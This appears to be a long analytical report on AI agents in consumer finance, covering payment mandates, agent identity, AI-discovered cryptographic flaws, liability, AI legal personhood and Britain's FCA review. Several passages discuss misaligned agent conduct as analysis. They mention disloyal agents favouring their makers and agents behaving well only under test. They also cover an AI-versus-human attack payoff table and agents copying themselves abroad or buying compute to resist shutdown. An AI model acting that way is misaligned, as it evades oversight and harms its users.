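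Linking an action to someone starts with an identifier for the agent. AP2 does not establish who an agent is. According to Eco, a payments company, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by adding a signed identity to the requests an agent sends to a website. The identifier has to be specific. Millions of people use Muse, so a bank that knows only that "Muse" made a payment cannot tell which customer it was acting for. The identifier must also lead to a person or company that can answer for the agent, much as a number plate leads to a car's registered keeper. A subagent's identifier would have to lead to the same person or company.

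Banks carry out "know your customer" checks before they open an account. "Know Your Agent" checks would similarly establish which company runs a software agent, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists these checks among the ways to keep people accountable for what their agents do. A bank would have to repeat the checks whenever the supplier changed the model behind an agent.

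Revocation, which means cancelling an agent's permission before it expires, is difficult because every shop and wallet that might accept the permission has to learn of the cancellation. AP2 advises making a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. *AAP* (2026), a draft internet standard for authorising agents, proposes sharing each cancellation between organisations within a fixed time.

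Spending limits reduce the damage in the meantime. Xiang and colleagues prove how much a thief who takes over an agent can spend before its owner cancels the mandate. If the account contains B, the mandate allows L in each period of length W, and the owner takes time T to cancel, the thief can take at most

min(B, L × (⌈T / W⌉ + 1))

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose the limit is $500 a day and the owner cancels after 36 hours. T / W is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so the thief can take up to $1,500. Even an owner who cancels within an hour could lose $1,000, because the thief might spend $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. A limit of $3,500 a week allows the same total spending, but 36 hours of theft could then cost up to $7,000. Short periods are therefore safer. The proof applies to a system that checks every payment against a running total, and a card network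 would need to keep the same kind of count.

Reputation records would let a shop or a user see how an agent had behaved before. Records based on the number of transactions are easy to fake, because software can trade with itself at almost no cost. One example is x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services with stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a steady value). It recorded 136.7 million payments in 280 days on one blockchain, but most were fictitious or internal to the companies running the services, according to research that Xiang and colleagues cite. Ratings from customers with a verified purchase would be harder to fake, though customers are poor judges of whether an agent has bargained badly or favoured its maker.

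Incident records would collect agents' failures. If one bank recorded that an update had caused an agent to pay bills twice, other banks could block large payments from that version the same day. Chan and colleagues also suggest tools for reversing an agent's actions, which would work better for a pending bank transfer than for a non-refundable flight.

### Who is setting the standards

The FIDO Alliance has one working group on how agents prove their authority and another on payments, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is working from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google to keep a shared record of what users approved.

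PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to look up what the customer allowed her agent to do. x402 has a narrower purpose and suits a program that pays a fraction of a cent for a piece of data, but it gives a household little help with disputing a purchase.

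In October, Meta and the AI company Sierra published draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy. Under the draft, a business can publish an entry point for agents, verify the identity of each agent that arrives and give it a session that no other agent can use. This addresses the banks' difficulty in telling agents from customers, but a business that can identify Muse may still refuse to serve it.

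The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and has since published a summary of the roughly 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the work would begin with basic requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and showing that someone had delegated a task to them. It will cover consumers as well as companies. Most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards rather than start again, which should make the work faster.

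PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, are trying to make their systems work together. If they fail, an agent might need one kind of permission for the supermarket and another for the airline, and its user would have to cancel permissions in more places.

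### When every purchase is within the limit

Suppose a woman moving into a new flat tells her agent to buy what she will need. She signs a mandate that lets it spend up to $500 per purchase at any of 20 shops for a month. It buys a bookcase for $480 that another shop on the list sells for $390. It splits a $900 order for a table and chairs into two purchases of $450. It also buys a coffee machine, although she drinks tea and not coffee. By the end of the month it has made 12 purchases averaging $400, a total of $4,800, when she had about $2,000 in mind.

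An agent can choose badly for its user even when every signature is valid and every purchase is within the limit. The more expensive purchase in Riedl and Desai's example of a disloyal agent would pass these checks. The records would prove that the user had given permission, which could make it harder for her to complain. The AP2 documentation claims only that the checks limit the worst possible loss if an agent chooses badly.

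A better mandate would have helped. AP2 lets users set a total budget, and a $2,000 cap would have stopped the agent after about five purchases, though those might still have been the wrong ones. AP2 can also restrict an agent to a list of products, but she would then have to choose the furniture herself, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

AP2 suits instructions that a person can state exactly. "Pay the electricity bill each month, up to £200, until the end of the year" translates almost directly into a payee, an amount, a frequency and an end date, but "Sort out my finances" is too vague to translate. Someone could write new kinds of limit, such as a rule against paying more than 5% above the lowest price at three named shops. But shops must reject any limit their software does not recognise, so a customer who used a new one could buy from few shops at first. The shop also checks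 some of the limits on what an agent may buy, even though it has an interest in making the sale.

An agent's ability matters more when its mandate is wider. If a buyer wants a table, a weak agent may find three that meet her limits, while a strong one may find 300, including a used one at half the price. The longer list helps her if the agent is loyal, but gives a disloyal agent more permitted purchases to choose from.

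Another response is to bring the user back for important decisions. The biometrics company iProov has published an experimental specification, HAPS, for cases where an agent stays within its permissions but does something its user did not intend. The agent pauses, the user sees exactly what it is about to do, and it proceeds only after she proves that she is present and approves. In Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, the company's chief executive, Andrew Bud, distinguishes an agent's permission to act from a person's approval of a specific action. Asking about all 12 purchases would probably lead to the meaningless approvals that Feng and colleagues describe, a risk Galluzzo calls "consent exhaustion". Asking about anything over $300 and the first purchase from each shop seems a reasonable compromise.

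### Privacy and open access

AP2 shows each company only the part of a mandate that company needs. If the woman had listed five acceptable pairs of shoes, the shop would learn only about the pair her agent bought. Her $200 limit goes to the companies that handle the payment, and the shop has to fix its price before it asks for a mandate. This matters because sellers in the bargaining simulations by Zhu and colleagues raised their prices when they learned a buyer's budget. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit afterwards and keep it on record for her next visit.

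Identity checks create a larger privacy problem. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of what a person's agent looked at and bought. Some companies want to go further and link agents to their users' biometric data. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity has launched a version of World ID, its biometric identity system, for transactions by agents. If biometric data is stolen, a person can't replace her eyes or fingerprints the way she could replace a password.

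A bakery that gets paid for a cake does not need to know whose agent ordered it. It would be safer for a bank or another trusted company to hold the user's identity and reveal it only if something went wrong. Agents could also use a different identifier at each shop. Both measures would make it slower to trace an agent that was causing harm in many places at once, so large transfers may justify stricter checks than groceries.

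The checks could also shut out small suppliers. If the company behind an agent signs its mandates, every shop and wallet has to decide which companies to trust. Most would start with Google, Meta and OpenAI, and someone running free software on a home computer might never be trusted. AP2's other method is more open, because a bank or similar institution gives the user a credential that she can use to authorise any agent. The institution would need to offer the credential on fair terms, since it could otherwise favour its own assistant.

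### What AI found in the cryptography

AP2's checks are reliable against a more able agent only if nobody can forge the signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet, while testing models it had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

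Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws their models found. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when the flaws were found, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). This secrecy makes it harder for criminals to repeat the work, but it also keeps banks and payment companies from judging for themselves how urgent the problem is.

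On 2 December, three US federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack is possible but still difficult or expensive, though nobody has confirmed that explanation.

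The signatures in AP2's sample data use elliptic curves, which also protect Bitcoin payments. The companies have not disclosed whether their findings affect elliptic-curve cryptography. If a thief learned to work out private keys from public ones, he could write a new mandate in the woman's name without stealing an existing one or taking over an agent. He could set any limit and expiry date, and the mandate would pass every check. Genuine records would also become weaker evidence, because a customer could claim that her signature was forged and a shop could say the same about its receipt.

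Limits that a bank or card network enforces in its own systems would still help. A forged mandate for $50,000 would fail if the bank had a separate $1,000 daily cap that nobody could raise with a signature alone. Returning to passwords would not help, because the encrypted connections that carry them to a website depend on similar cryptography.

The longer-term remedy is to replace the signatures. Each AP2 message specifies its signature method, so engineers could adopt a post-quantum method without redesigning the protocol. Signatures under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, take up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the kind in AP2's samples, but that is manageable for an online purchase. Updating phones, wallets, shops and card networks will be harder, and an old method remains a risk for as long as some of them accept it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving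 their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected.

Newer signature methods could also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to considerably weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack didn't affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old methods and can test the new ones before depending on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. Payment companies that adopt signed mandates now should make sure they can change the signature method quickly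 and more than once.

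## Who answers for an agent's losses: liability and legal status

A signed mandate can prove that an agent had permission to act, but someone still has to bear the loss if the action turns out badly. Suppose a couple has $40,000 in savings and tells a personal agent, "Find our savings a better home than the bank, and don't do anything reckless." The agent compares several hundred options and moves the whole sum to a private company that lends to property developers and pays 8% a year. The company collapses nine months later.

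The couple pays a subscription to the agent's supplier, which runs the agent on a model developed by another company. The couple bears the loss unless the supplier, the developer or the lending company has to compensate them. Regulation E would probably not help, because they gave the agent access to the account themselves. The rules below are mostly American and vary between states.

### What the couple had authorised

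The first question in agency law is whether the agent had authority. A human agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone told to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery may choose the courier, but if they spend $150 they may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. If the couple had set a limit of $10,000 per investment, a human adviser who invested $40,000 could owe them up to $30,000. Software has no money of its own, so the couple would have to show that the supplier must pay instead.

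If the couple's only relevant instruction was "don't do anything reckless," they have to prove that no reasonable agent would have thought the investment was allowed. The agent's reasoning may be too complex for any witness to reconstruct, but a court can instead ask what an ordinary person would have understood by the instruction. Many people would consider it reckless to put all their savings into one private lender. Even if the court agrees, the lender could argue that it reasonably relied on the control the couple had given the agent over their account.

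The couple could also become defendants if, for example, their agent had posted false claims about a rival lender. Kolt explains that under the US restatement, principals are liable for wrongs their agents commit within their authority, and for harm caused by carelessly choosing or supervising an agent. Kolt also warns against tying liability too closely to control, because people could then avoid liability by supervising their agents less.

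### Suing the supplier for negligence

To win a negligence claim, the couple must prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Proving the duty is difficult because, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes, US law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident. There are exceptions for some professional advice and for carelessly giving people false information. The couple could also sue under their contract, but Eliza Mik notes in a review for Jotwell that suppliers provide software "as-is", with few guarantees.

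In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The mistake was easy to prove, because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy.

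The couple's case is harder because sound investments sometimes fail. If the agent correctly estimated a 5% chance of failure, about one in 20 such investments would fail even though nobody misjudged the risk. As with the 30-year pension plan, there may also be no human expert who can testify whether the estimate was sensible.

Courts also tend to hold people responsible only for harm they should have foreseen. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield therefore predicts that courts will struggle to hold people responsible for everything an unpredictable agent does (*How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, 2024). Suppliers have a stronger defence when the agent's mistake is more unusual. Under a California law in force since January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that it caused the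 harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The couple would do better to challenge the supplier's conduct than the agent's reasoning. A simple rule against putting more than 10% of a customer's savings into one private company would have limited their loss to $4,000. If a careful supplier would have had such a rule, the court can attribute the other $36,000 to its absence without needing to understand the model.

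The agent's record could also help the couple. Suppose it made 200 similar investments and put the chance of failure at 5% each time. About ten should have failed. If 40 did, the estimates were probably wrong, however sophisticated the reasoning. The supplier could reply that property lenders often fail together in a slump, so 40 failures in one bad year are weaker evidence of wrong estimates than 40 unrelated failures would be. The couple would also need a court order to get the records.

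### Was the model defective?

Product liability would let the couple sue the model's developer even though they have no contract with it. They would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their loss. If they claim the design was defective, many US courts also expect evidence that a safer design was feasible.

Researchers could look for that evidence by running the agent again. If the original version chose the lender in 300 of 1,000 attempts and a version with an extra safeguard chose it in only ten, the couple would have a strong argument that the safeguard mattered, even without knowing why the model behaved as it did. But the test requires the old model, the agent's instructions and the information it had at the time, and the companies may not have kept them all.

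US courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. The couple would also face the problem that product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not losses from a bad investment.

A new EU directive has the same limitation. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not lost savings. The directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely. That would help people who suffer such harm from an agent nobody understands. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

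Even without these obstacles, the companies could blame each other. The developer could say the supplier gave the agent poor instructions, and the supplier could say the model had poor judgement. Kolt suggests considering who could best have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Here that would usually be the supplier, which can limit transfers and buy insurance. The argument for holding the developer liable would be stronger if it had known that the model underestimated risk and had not told the supplier.

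### The company that took the money

If the lending company lied about its finances, the couple's best legal claim may be against it. A contract is voidable if a fraudulent or important false statement induced one party to agree and that party was justified in relying on it. The deceived party can then cancel the contract. But software read the statement here, and the couple may never have seen it. They could run the agent again without the false statement to see whether it still chose the lender.

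Singapore's highest court considered a related question in 2020, after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether a mistake made the contracts invalid, the court looked at what the programmer had known. That approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody who trained the couple's agent had this lender in mind.

If the lender was honest, the couple may have no claim against it. Some private investments are open only to people with enough income or wealth, and a firm that relied on an agent's word that the couple qualified could be breaking the rules. But a successful claim against a failed company may be worth little. If the company can repay 10 cents on the dollar, the couple gets $4,000.

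### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the supplier would have to pay for harm its agent caused even if nobody had been careless. The couple would need to prove only that the agent made the transfer and that they lost money as a result. This rule depends less than any of the others on whether a court can follow the agent's reasoning.

If strict liability applied to every investment, the supplier would become a guarantor. Customers could keep their gains and claim back their losses, so they would have a strong incentive to ask for riskier investments. Strict liability would work better for a short list of events, such as exceeding a stated limit, paying the wrong person or putting more than a fixed share of someone's savings in one place.

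Winning a claim achieves little if the supplier cannot pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that companies can arrange their affairs so that a successful claimant finds little to collect. Requiring suppliers to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers, would address this. If a supplier had a million customers and one in 500 suffered a covered loss of $40,000 each year, annual claims would total $80 million, or $80 per customer, before the insurer's costs.

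Losses may come all at once, because the same model may recommend the same lender to many people. If 5% of those customers had each put $40,000 into that lender, its collapse would cost $2 billion, equal to 25 years of expected claims. An insurer would therefore want to limit how much of its customers' money an agent could place with one firm, which would protect households too. Insurers can set premiums from past claims without understanding how a model reasons, but they can't do this for a new model, which has no claims history.

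### Agents that refuse to break the law

Liability rules mostly apply after a loss. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that such rules are enough in high-stakes settings, because a sophisticated agent's illegal behaviour may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove. They propose that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and to refuse when a user asks for something illegal. They contrast this kind of agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it.

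Current models can already read and reason about statutes, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code. The law would treat agents as "legal actors", with duties but no rights, while the people behind them remained accountable. Governments could require agents to pass tests before using them in high-stakes roles, and courts could let people cancel bad contracts that a law-breaking agent had talked them into.

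None of this would have stopped the couple's agent from making a lawful but foolish investment. The agent might have had a legal duty of reasonable care, but it would have had to judge whether the investment was careful, and that is the judgment it got wrong. The proposal would have helped more if the lending company had also used an agent to sell its investments, because a law-following sales agent would have refused to lie about the company's finances. Households may benefit more from other people's agents obeying the law than from their own agents doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about applying the idea to government and are unsure when to require it elsewhere.

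Many laws also depend on intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating intent as a disposition to pursue some end, which researchers could test without deciding whether an AI system has a mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI agents do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a million agents moving savings out of a bank within a minute could start a run, even if each agent obeyed every existing law.

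Testing is the other weak point, because a very capable agent might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), but the report is not intended to present a consensus.

### Finding someone to sue

The couple may not know who is behind the agent that sold them the investment, even though they know who supplied their own. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register of autonomous agents. If lawmakers made a person or company answer for each agent, the agent's entry would name that person or company and give an address for legal papers. US states already require something similar of companies that do business there.

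Businesses would have to check that an agent was registered before dealing with it, much as employers check that a new recruit is allowed to work. A regulator could then stop a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration, even if its supplier refused to switch it off. Payment companies are developing technical identifiers that could support such checks. But Hadfield argues that private schemes bind only their members, so a public register is needed to protect everyone else.

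A register would help under almost any liability rule, because all such rules require a defendant. It would not show that anyone had been careless or provide money to pay the couple. It would help least against fraud, because a dishonest lender has no reason to check an agent's registration. The couple's bank would have to refuse the payment instead.

It is also harder to define what a registration covers when the thing registered is software. Hadfield notes that an agent can run in several places at once, or disappear and return in another form. One entry for a million copies would reveal little about a particular customer's agent, while a separate entry for each could create an enormous database of which agents people use. Cancelling a registration could also hurt households that depend on the agent. A regulator could limit the harm by blocking new investments immediately but letting the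 agent pay existing bills for another month.

### Letting AI systems own property

Hadfield thinks courts may eventually need to let people sue agents directly, as they sue companies. The agents would then need assets or insurance. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and argue that some AI systems should have rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and pursue goals that people did not intend. Such systems would be far more capable than the agent that lost the couple's savings.

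Salib and Goldstein mainly aim to prevent conflict between people and AI. Today the owner of an AI system may keep everything it earns, break any promise made to it and delete it. A system with its own goals would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to disable it first. The table shows Salib and Goldstein's illustrative payoffs for each side.

| | If the other side attacks | If the other side does not attack |
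|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Do not attack | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing power for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

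This calculation treats a trade far in the future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more. The numbers are illustrative, but peace would depend on how valuable and how frequent the trades were.

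Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits. Even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. An AI system that could win while losing almost nothing, or that needed nothing from people, would also have no reason to keep trading.

Companies and trusts have legal rights without being conscious, which is how *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers the common objection that software cannot have rights because it is not conscious. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a stronger, practical objection from critics, that a legally separate AI system could shield its makers from liability. A supplier might give each agent $5,000 and make it solely responsible for its mistakes. If the couple then won a $40,000 judgment, they could collect only $5,000. Some supporters of separate legal status would require the AI system to carry insurance and would hold its creators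 liable only for egregious conduct, but this protects the couple only if the policy covers bad investments.

Lawmakers have mostly moved against legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU has dropped the idea, according to *Toward Web 4.0*. Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property and keep people responsible for the harm those systems cause. Such laws prevent suppliers from using an AI system as a liability shield, but they also rule out suing an agent for its own money. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) suggests a compromise in which companies could be set up for AI systems if necessary, under the usual corporate rules and with any limit on liability made clear.

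### Money that no person controls

Suppose an AI agent ran the lending company, earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept operating after its owner died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares ownerless agents like this to ships, which courts can seize and sell to pay for harm when the owners are out of reach. A court could similarly take an agent's money or order its software stopped.

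Unlike a ship, an agent could copy itself to another country. If the agent kept its money in a bank, the court could order the bank to freeze the account. If it held cryptocurrency and only the agent had the key, no person could carry out a freezing order. Registration could therefore require agents to keep enough money to cover likely claims, and to keep it with an institution that obeys the courts.

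Fines might also deter an agent that owns assets, if it needs money to pursue its goals. But its interest in money could conflict with a household's, which is a reason not to hire such an agent.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also make it harder to switch an agent off. A supplier can now delete a faulty agent whenever it likes, but under the proposal the agent could sue over its deliberate destruction. The agent could also accumulate wealth for a very long time. If it invested $10,000 at 7% a year and reinvested the returns, it would have about $8.7 million after a century. Companies can last that long too, but people own their shares and can usually vote to close them.

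Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. Enforcing this condition would require people to know why an AI system bought something. An agent that bought more computing power might be improving its lending decisions or preparing to resist shutdown, and its overseers might not be able to tell which.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies can assign the rights and duties of personhood separately. A legislature could therefore let courts use an ownerless agent's money to repay people like the couple without giving the agent a right to keep the rest. Someone would still have to decide where the remaining money goes, and a government that received it would have a financial reason to let profitable ownerless agents keep running.

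## How Britain's financial regulator is preparing

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is trying to act before people lose money, whereas courts usually decide who must pay afterwards. In Britain, the company that supplied the couple's agent might have needed the FCA's permission before the agent could choose an investment for them.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, how AI could change household finance by 2030. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and published his review on 6 July 2026. At the time, he expected consumers to have agents acting for them "soon".

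### Where the existing rules come under strain

Mills concludes that Britain's rules for financial firms are sound and need adapting, not replacing. The two sets of rules that matter most for AI agents are the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers.

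He rates five areas of regulation against the five human roles, which run from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who only monitors the results.

| Area of regulation | Role at which it gets harder to apply | Role at which serious strain begins |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Approver | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Approver | Observer |
| Line between financial advice and general guidance | Consultant | Approver |
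| Regulatory perimeter (which activities need FCA permission) | Collaborator | Consultant |
| Operational resilience (keeping services running) | Operator | Approver |

Overall, he finds that the rules work while people make the decisions, but come under strain once AI prepares or takes the action. That fits the first two rows well. The rules in the last two come under strain sooner, because a chatbot can sway a decision without making it, and a hundred firms can depend on one supplier even if they only use its AI to summarise documents. The ratings are informed judgements that nobody has yet tested against a serious failure.

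### A human on the hook

A firm has "a human on the hook" if a particular person will face consequences when its AI causes harm. Kolt points out that fines and prison deter executives but not software. Mills adds that personal accountability is especially useful if firms are racing to adopt AI, because a firm might treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

A senior manager, however, must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. This duty is fairly clear for someone who approves loans, but much less clear for a hypothetical executive whose agent makes 10,000 savings transfers a day and who reviews the results afterwards.

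Suppose one transfer in 200 is wrong, and her staff check a random 100 each day. The chance that they find no errors on a given day is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

They would have a 92% chance of finding at least one wrong transfer within five days, but by then the agent would have made about 250 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding one on the first day, they would need to check about 600 transfers.

The executive can't reasonably answer for each transfer, so she has to answer for the arrangements around them: what the agent may do, how her staff tested it, how many transfers they check and who can stop it. Mills warns of a gap between what an AI system does and anyone's ability to exercise "meaningful human control" over it. He wants the FCA to explain what counts as reasonable steps in such cases. Without that explanation, the FCA might punish an executive for an error that nobody could have caught,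 or let her off because she kept good paperwork. The firm would still be responsible for following the rules, but the threat to individual executives, which makes the regime effective, would be weaker.

### Harm that no single firm can see

The FCA mostly supervises firms one at a time. Mills thinks this approach will miss some of the harm that AI causes, because many firms rely on a few American models and cloud companies. A fault in one model could affect all of them at once, and automation could spread the damage before anyone noticed. Firms that use similar models might also all stop serving the same kind of customer.

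For example, an update to a shared model might cause 50 lenders to reject some applicants wrongly. If each lender normally receives 100 complaints a month, give or take about 10, a rise to 110 would not alarm any of them. But a regulator that added up the figures would see total complaints rise from 5,000 to 5,500, an increase about seven times the normal variation of 71.

This calculation assumes that complaints at different lenders vary independently, but higher interest rates could also increase complaints everywhere. The regulator would therefore need to compare these lenders with others that used a different model, which requires knowing which firms use which models. Mills warns that regulators may have only limited information about this.

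Britain already has a partial remedy. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, which puts its services to financial firms under direct oversight. That would help if a major model stopped working, but less so if the model kept working and made slightly worse decisions.

### Seven recommendations, six of them taken up

Mills recommends that the FCA consider:

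- reviewing the regulatory perimeter;
- coordinating better with other regulators, including a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms;
- monitoring the move towards autonomous AI and adapting the rules to it;
- expanding its AI Lab, where firms test their systems, so that the FCA can assess models without relying on what firms and developers say about them;
- laying the foundations for agents that handle money;
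- using AI agents in its own supervision;
- bringing organisations together to develop a free, AI-enabled service that helps people manage their finances.

The FCA is building the first six of Mills's seven proposals into its current work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It decided against the seventh, a new public service, and will build on existing projects instead. Mills had proposed the service partly because the best AI might otherwise be available only to people who pay for it, or come with commercial interests attached. Of the seven proposals, this one would most directly have given households an alternative to an assistant that earns money from sellers.

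### General-purpose assistants and the perimeter

A company needs the FCA's permission to carry on a regulated activity as a business, whatever kind of company it is. The rule applies to a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist. The government and Parliament decide which activities are regulated.

This approach has the advantage of not depending on any particular technology, but conversations with AI are hard to fit into it. A woman might ask a chatbot how pension fees work, which is general information and falls outside the perimeter. If she then mentions her age, her savings and the two pensions she is considering, and asks in the same conversation which to choose, the answer may amount to regulated advice.

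Regulated firms complain that the rules unfairly favour general-purpose chatbots. The firms can offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of similar customers, but they need further permission to give personal advice. A chatbot may tailor its answer to one person without having the same duties. The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest.

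Mills wanted the FCA to review such tools within three to six months, which would mean by 6 January 2027. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are. He also suggested that it consider asking for stronger powers in the longer term. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the regulator was not asking for new powers yet, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He accepted that the perimeter for AI and advice might eventually have to move, but said this was a question for society and Parliament.

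On 24 November, Meta launched Muse in Britain and the FCA published a statement on AI agents. The FCA said that a company could not avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists activities that may need permission, including payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice.

The British version of Meta's Muse can renew car insurance and chase refunds. Unlike the American version, it cannot access bank balances, investments or mortgages to give personal financial guidance, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Meta says it wants to connect Muse to British banks, but only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

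This is the best evidence so far that acting early can work. Meta left out the riskiest features before launch, whereas American banks found agents already inside their customers' accounts. But it is only one case, and Meta may have had other reasons to start with a limited product. People can also type their bank balance into a chatbot and ask what to do with the money. The FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of such answers. A disclaimer might make people more cautious, but it would not give them a way to recover money they lost by following a wrong answer.

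### Foundations for agents that handle money

Mills distinguishes between agentic payments, such as buying a train ticket, and agentic finance, in which an agent might manage someone's savings, insurance and debts. In agentic finance, an agent that moves savings to a better account, for example, must be able to read the balance, identify itself and its customer, prove what it is allowed to do and make the transfer. There must also be a record of what it did, and it must be clear who pays if it makes a mistake. If any of these is missing, the customer has to step in or accept a risk she may not know about.

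Signed mandates such as AP2's cover permission for card purchases, but Mills notes that existing payment rules assume a person approves each payment. He describes four ways to agree on common standards. The FCA could develop a protocol for firms to follow, or set standards through Open Finance, a programme to extend open banking's data sharing to products such as savings, investments and insurance. It could also work with regulators abroad or those of other industries in Britain.

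He prefers Open Finance, because work on it has started and its standards would apply to many kinds of firm. But agents may spread before those standards are ready. Google, Visa, Mastercard and others are already writing their own standards, and the longer the FCA takes, the more it will have to accept what they have built.

The FCA said in October that it would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework covering agents' identity, authority, accountability and transactions. Until that framework exists, firms are expected under the November statement to work out for themselves how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how she can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. American banks faced the same questions in October, and so far the FCA has warned British banks about them more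 than it has answered them. According to The Paypers, the FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms.

### What small trials can show

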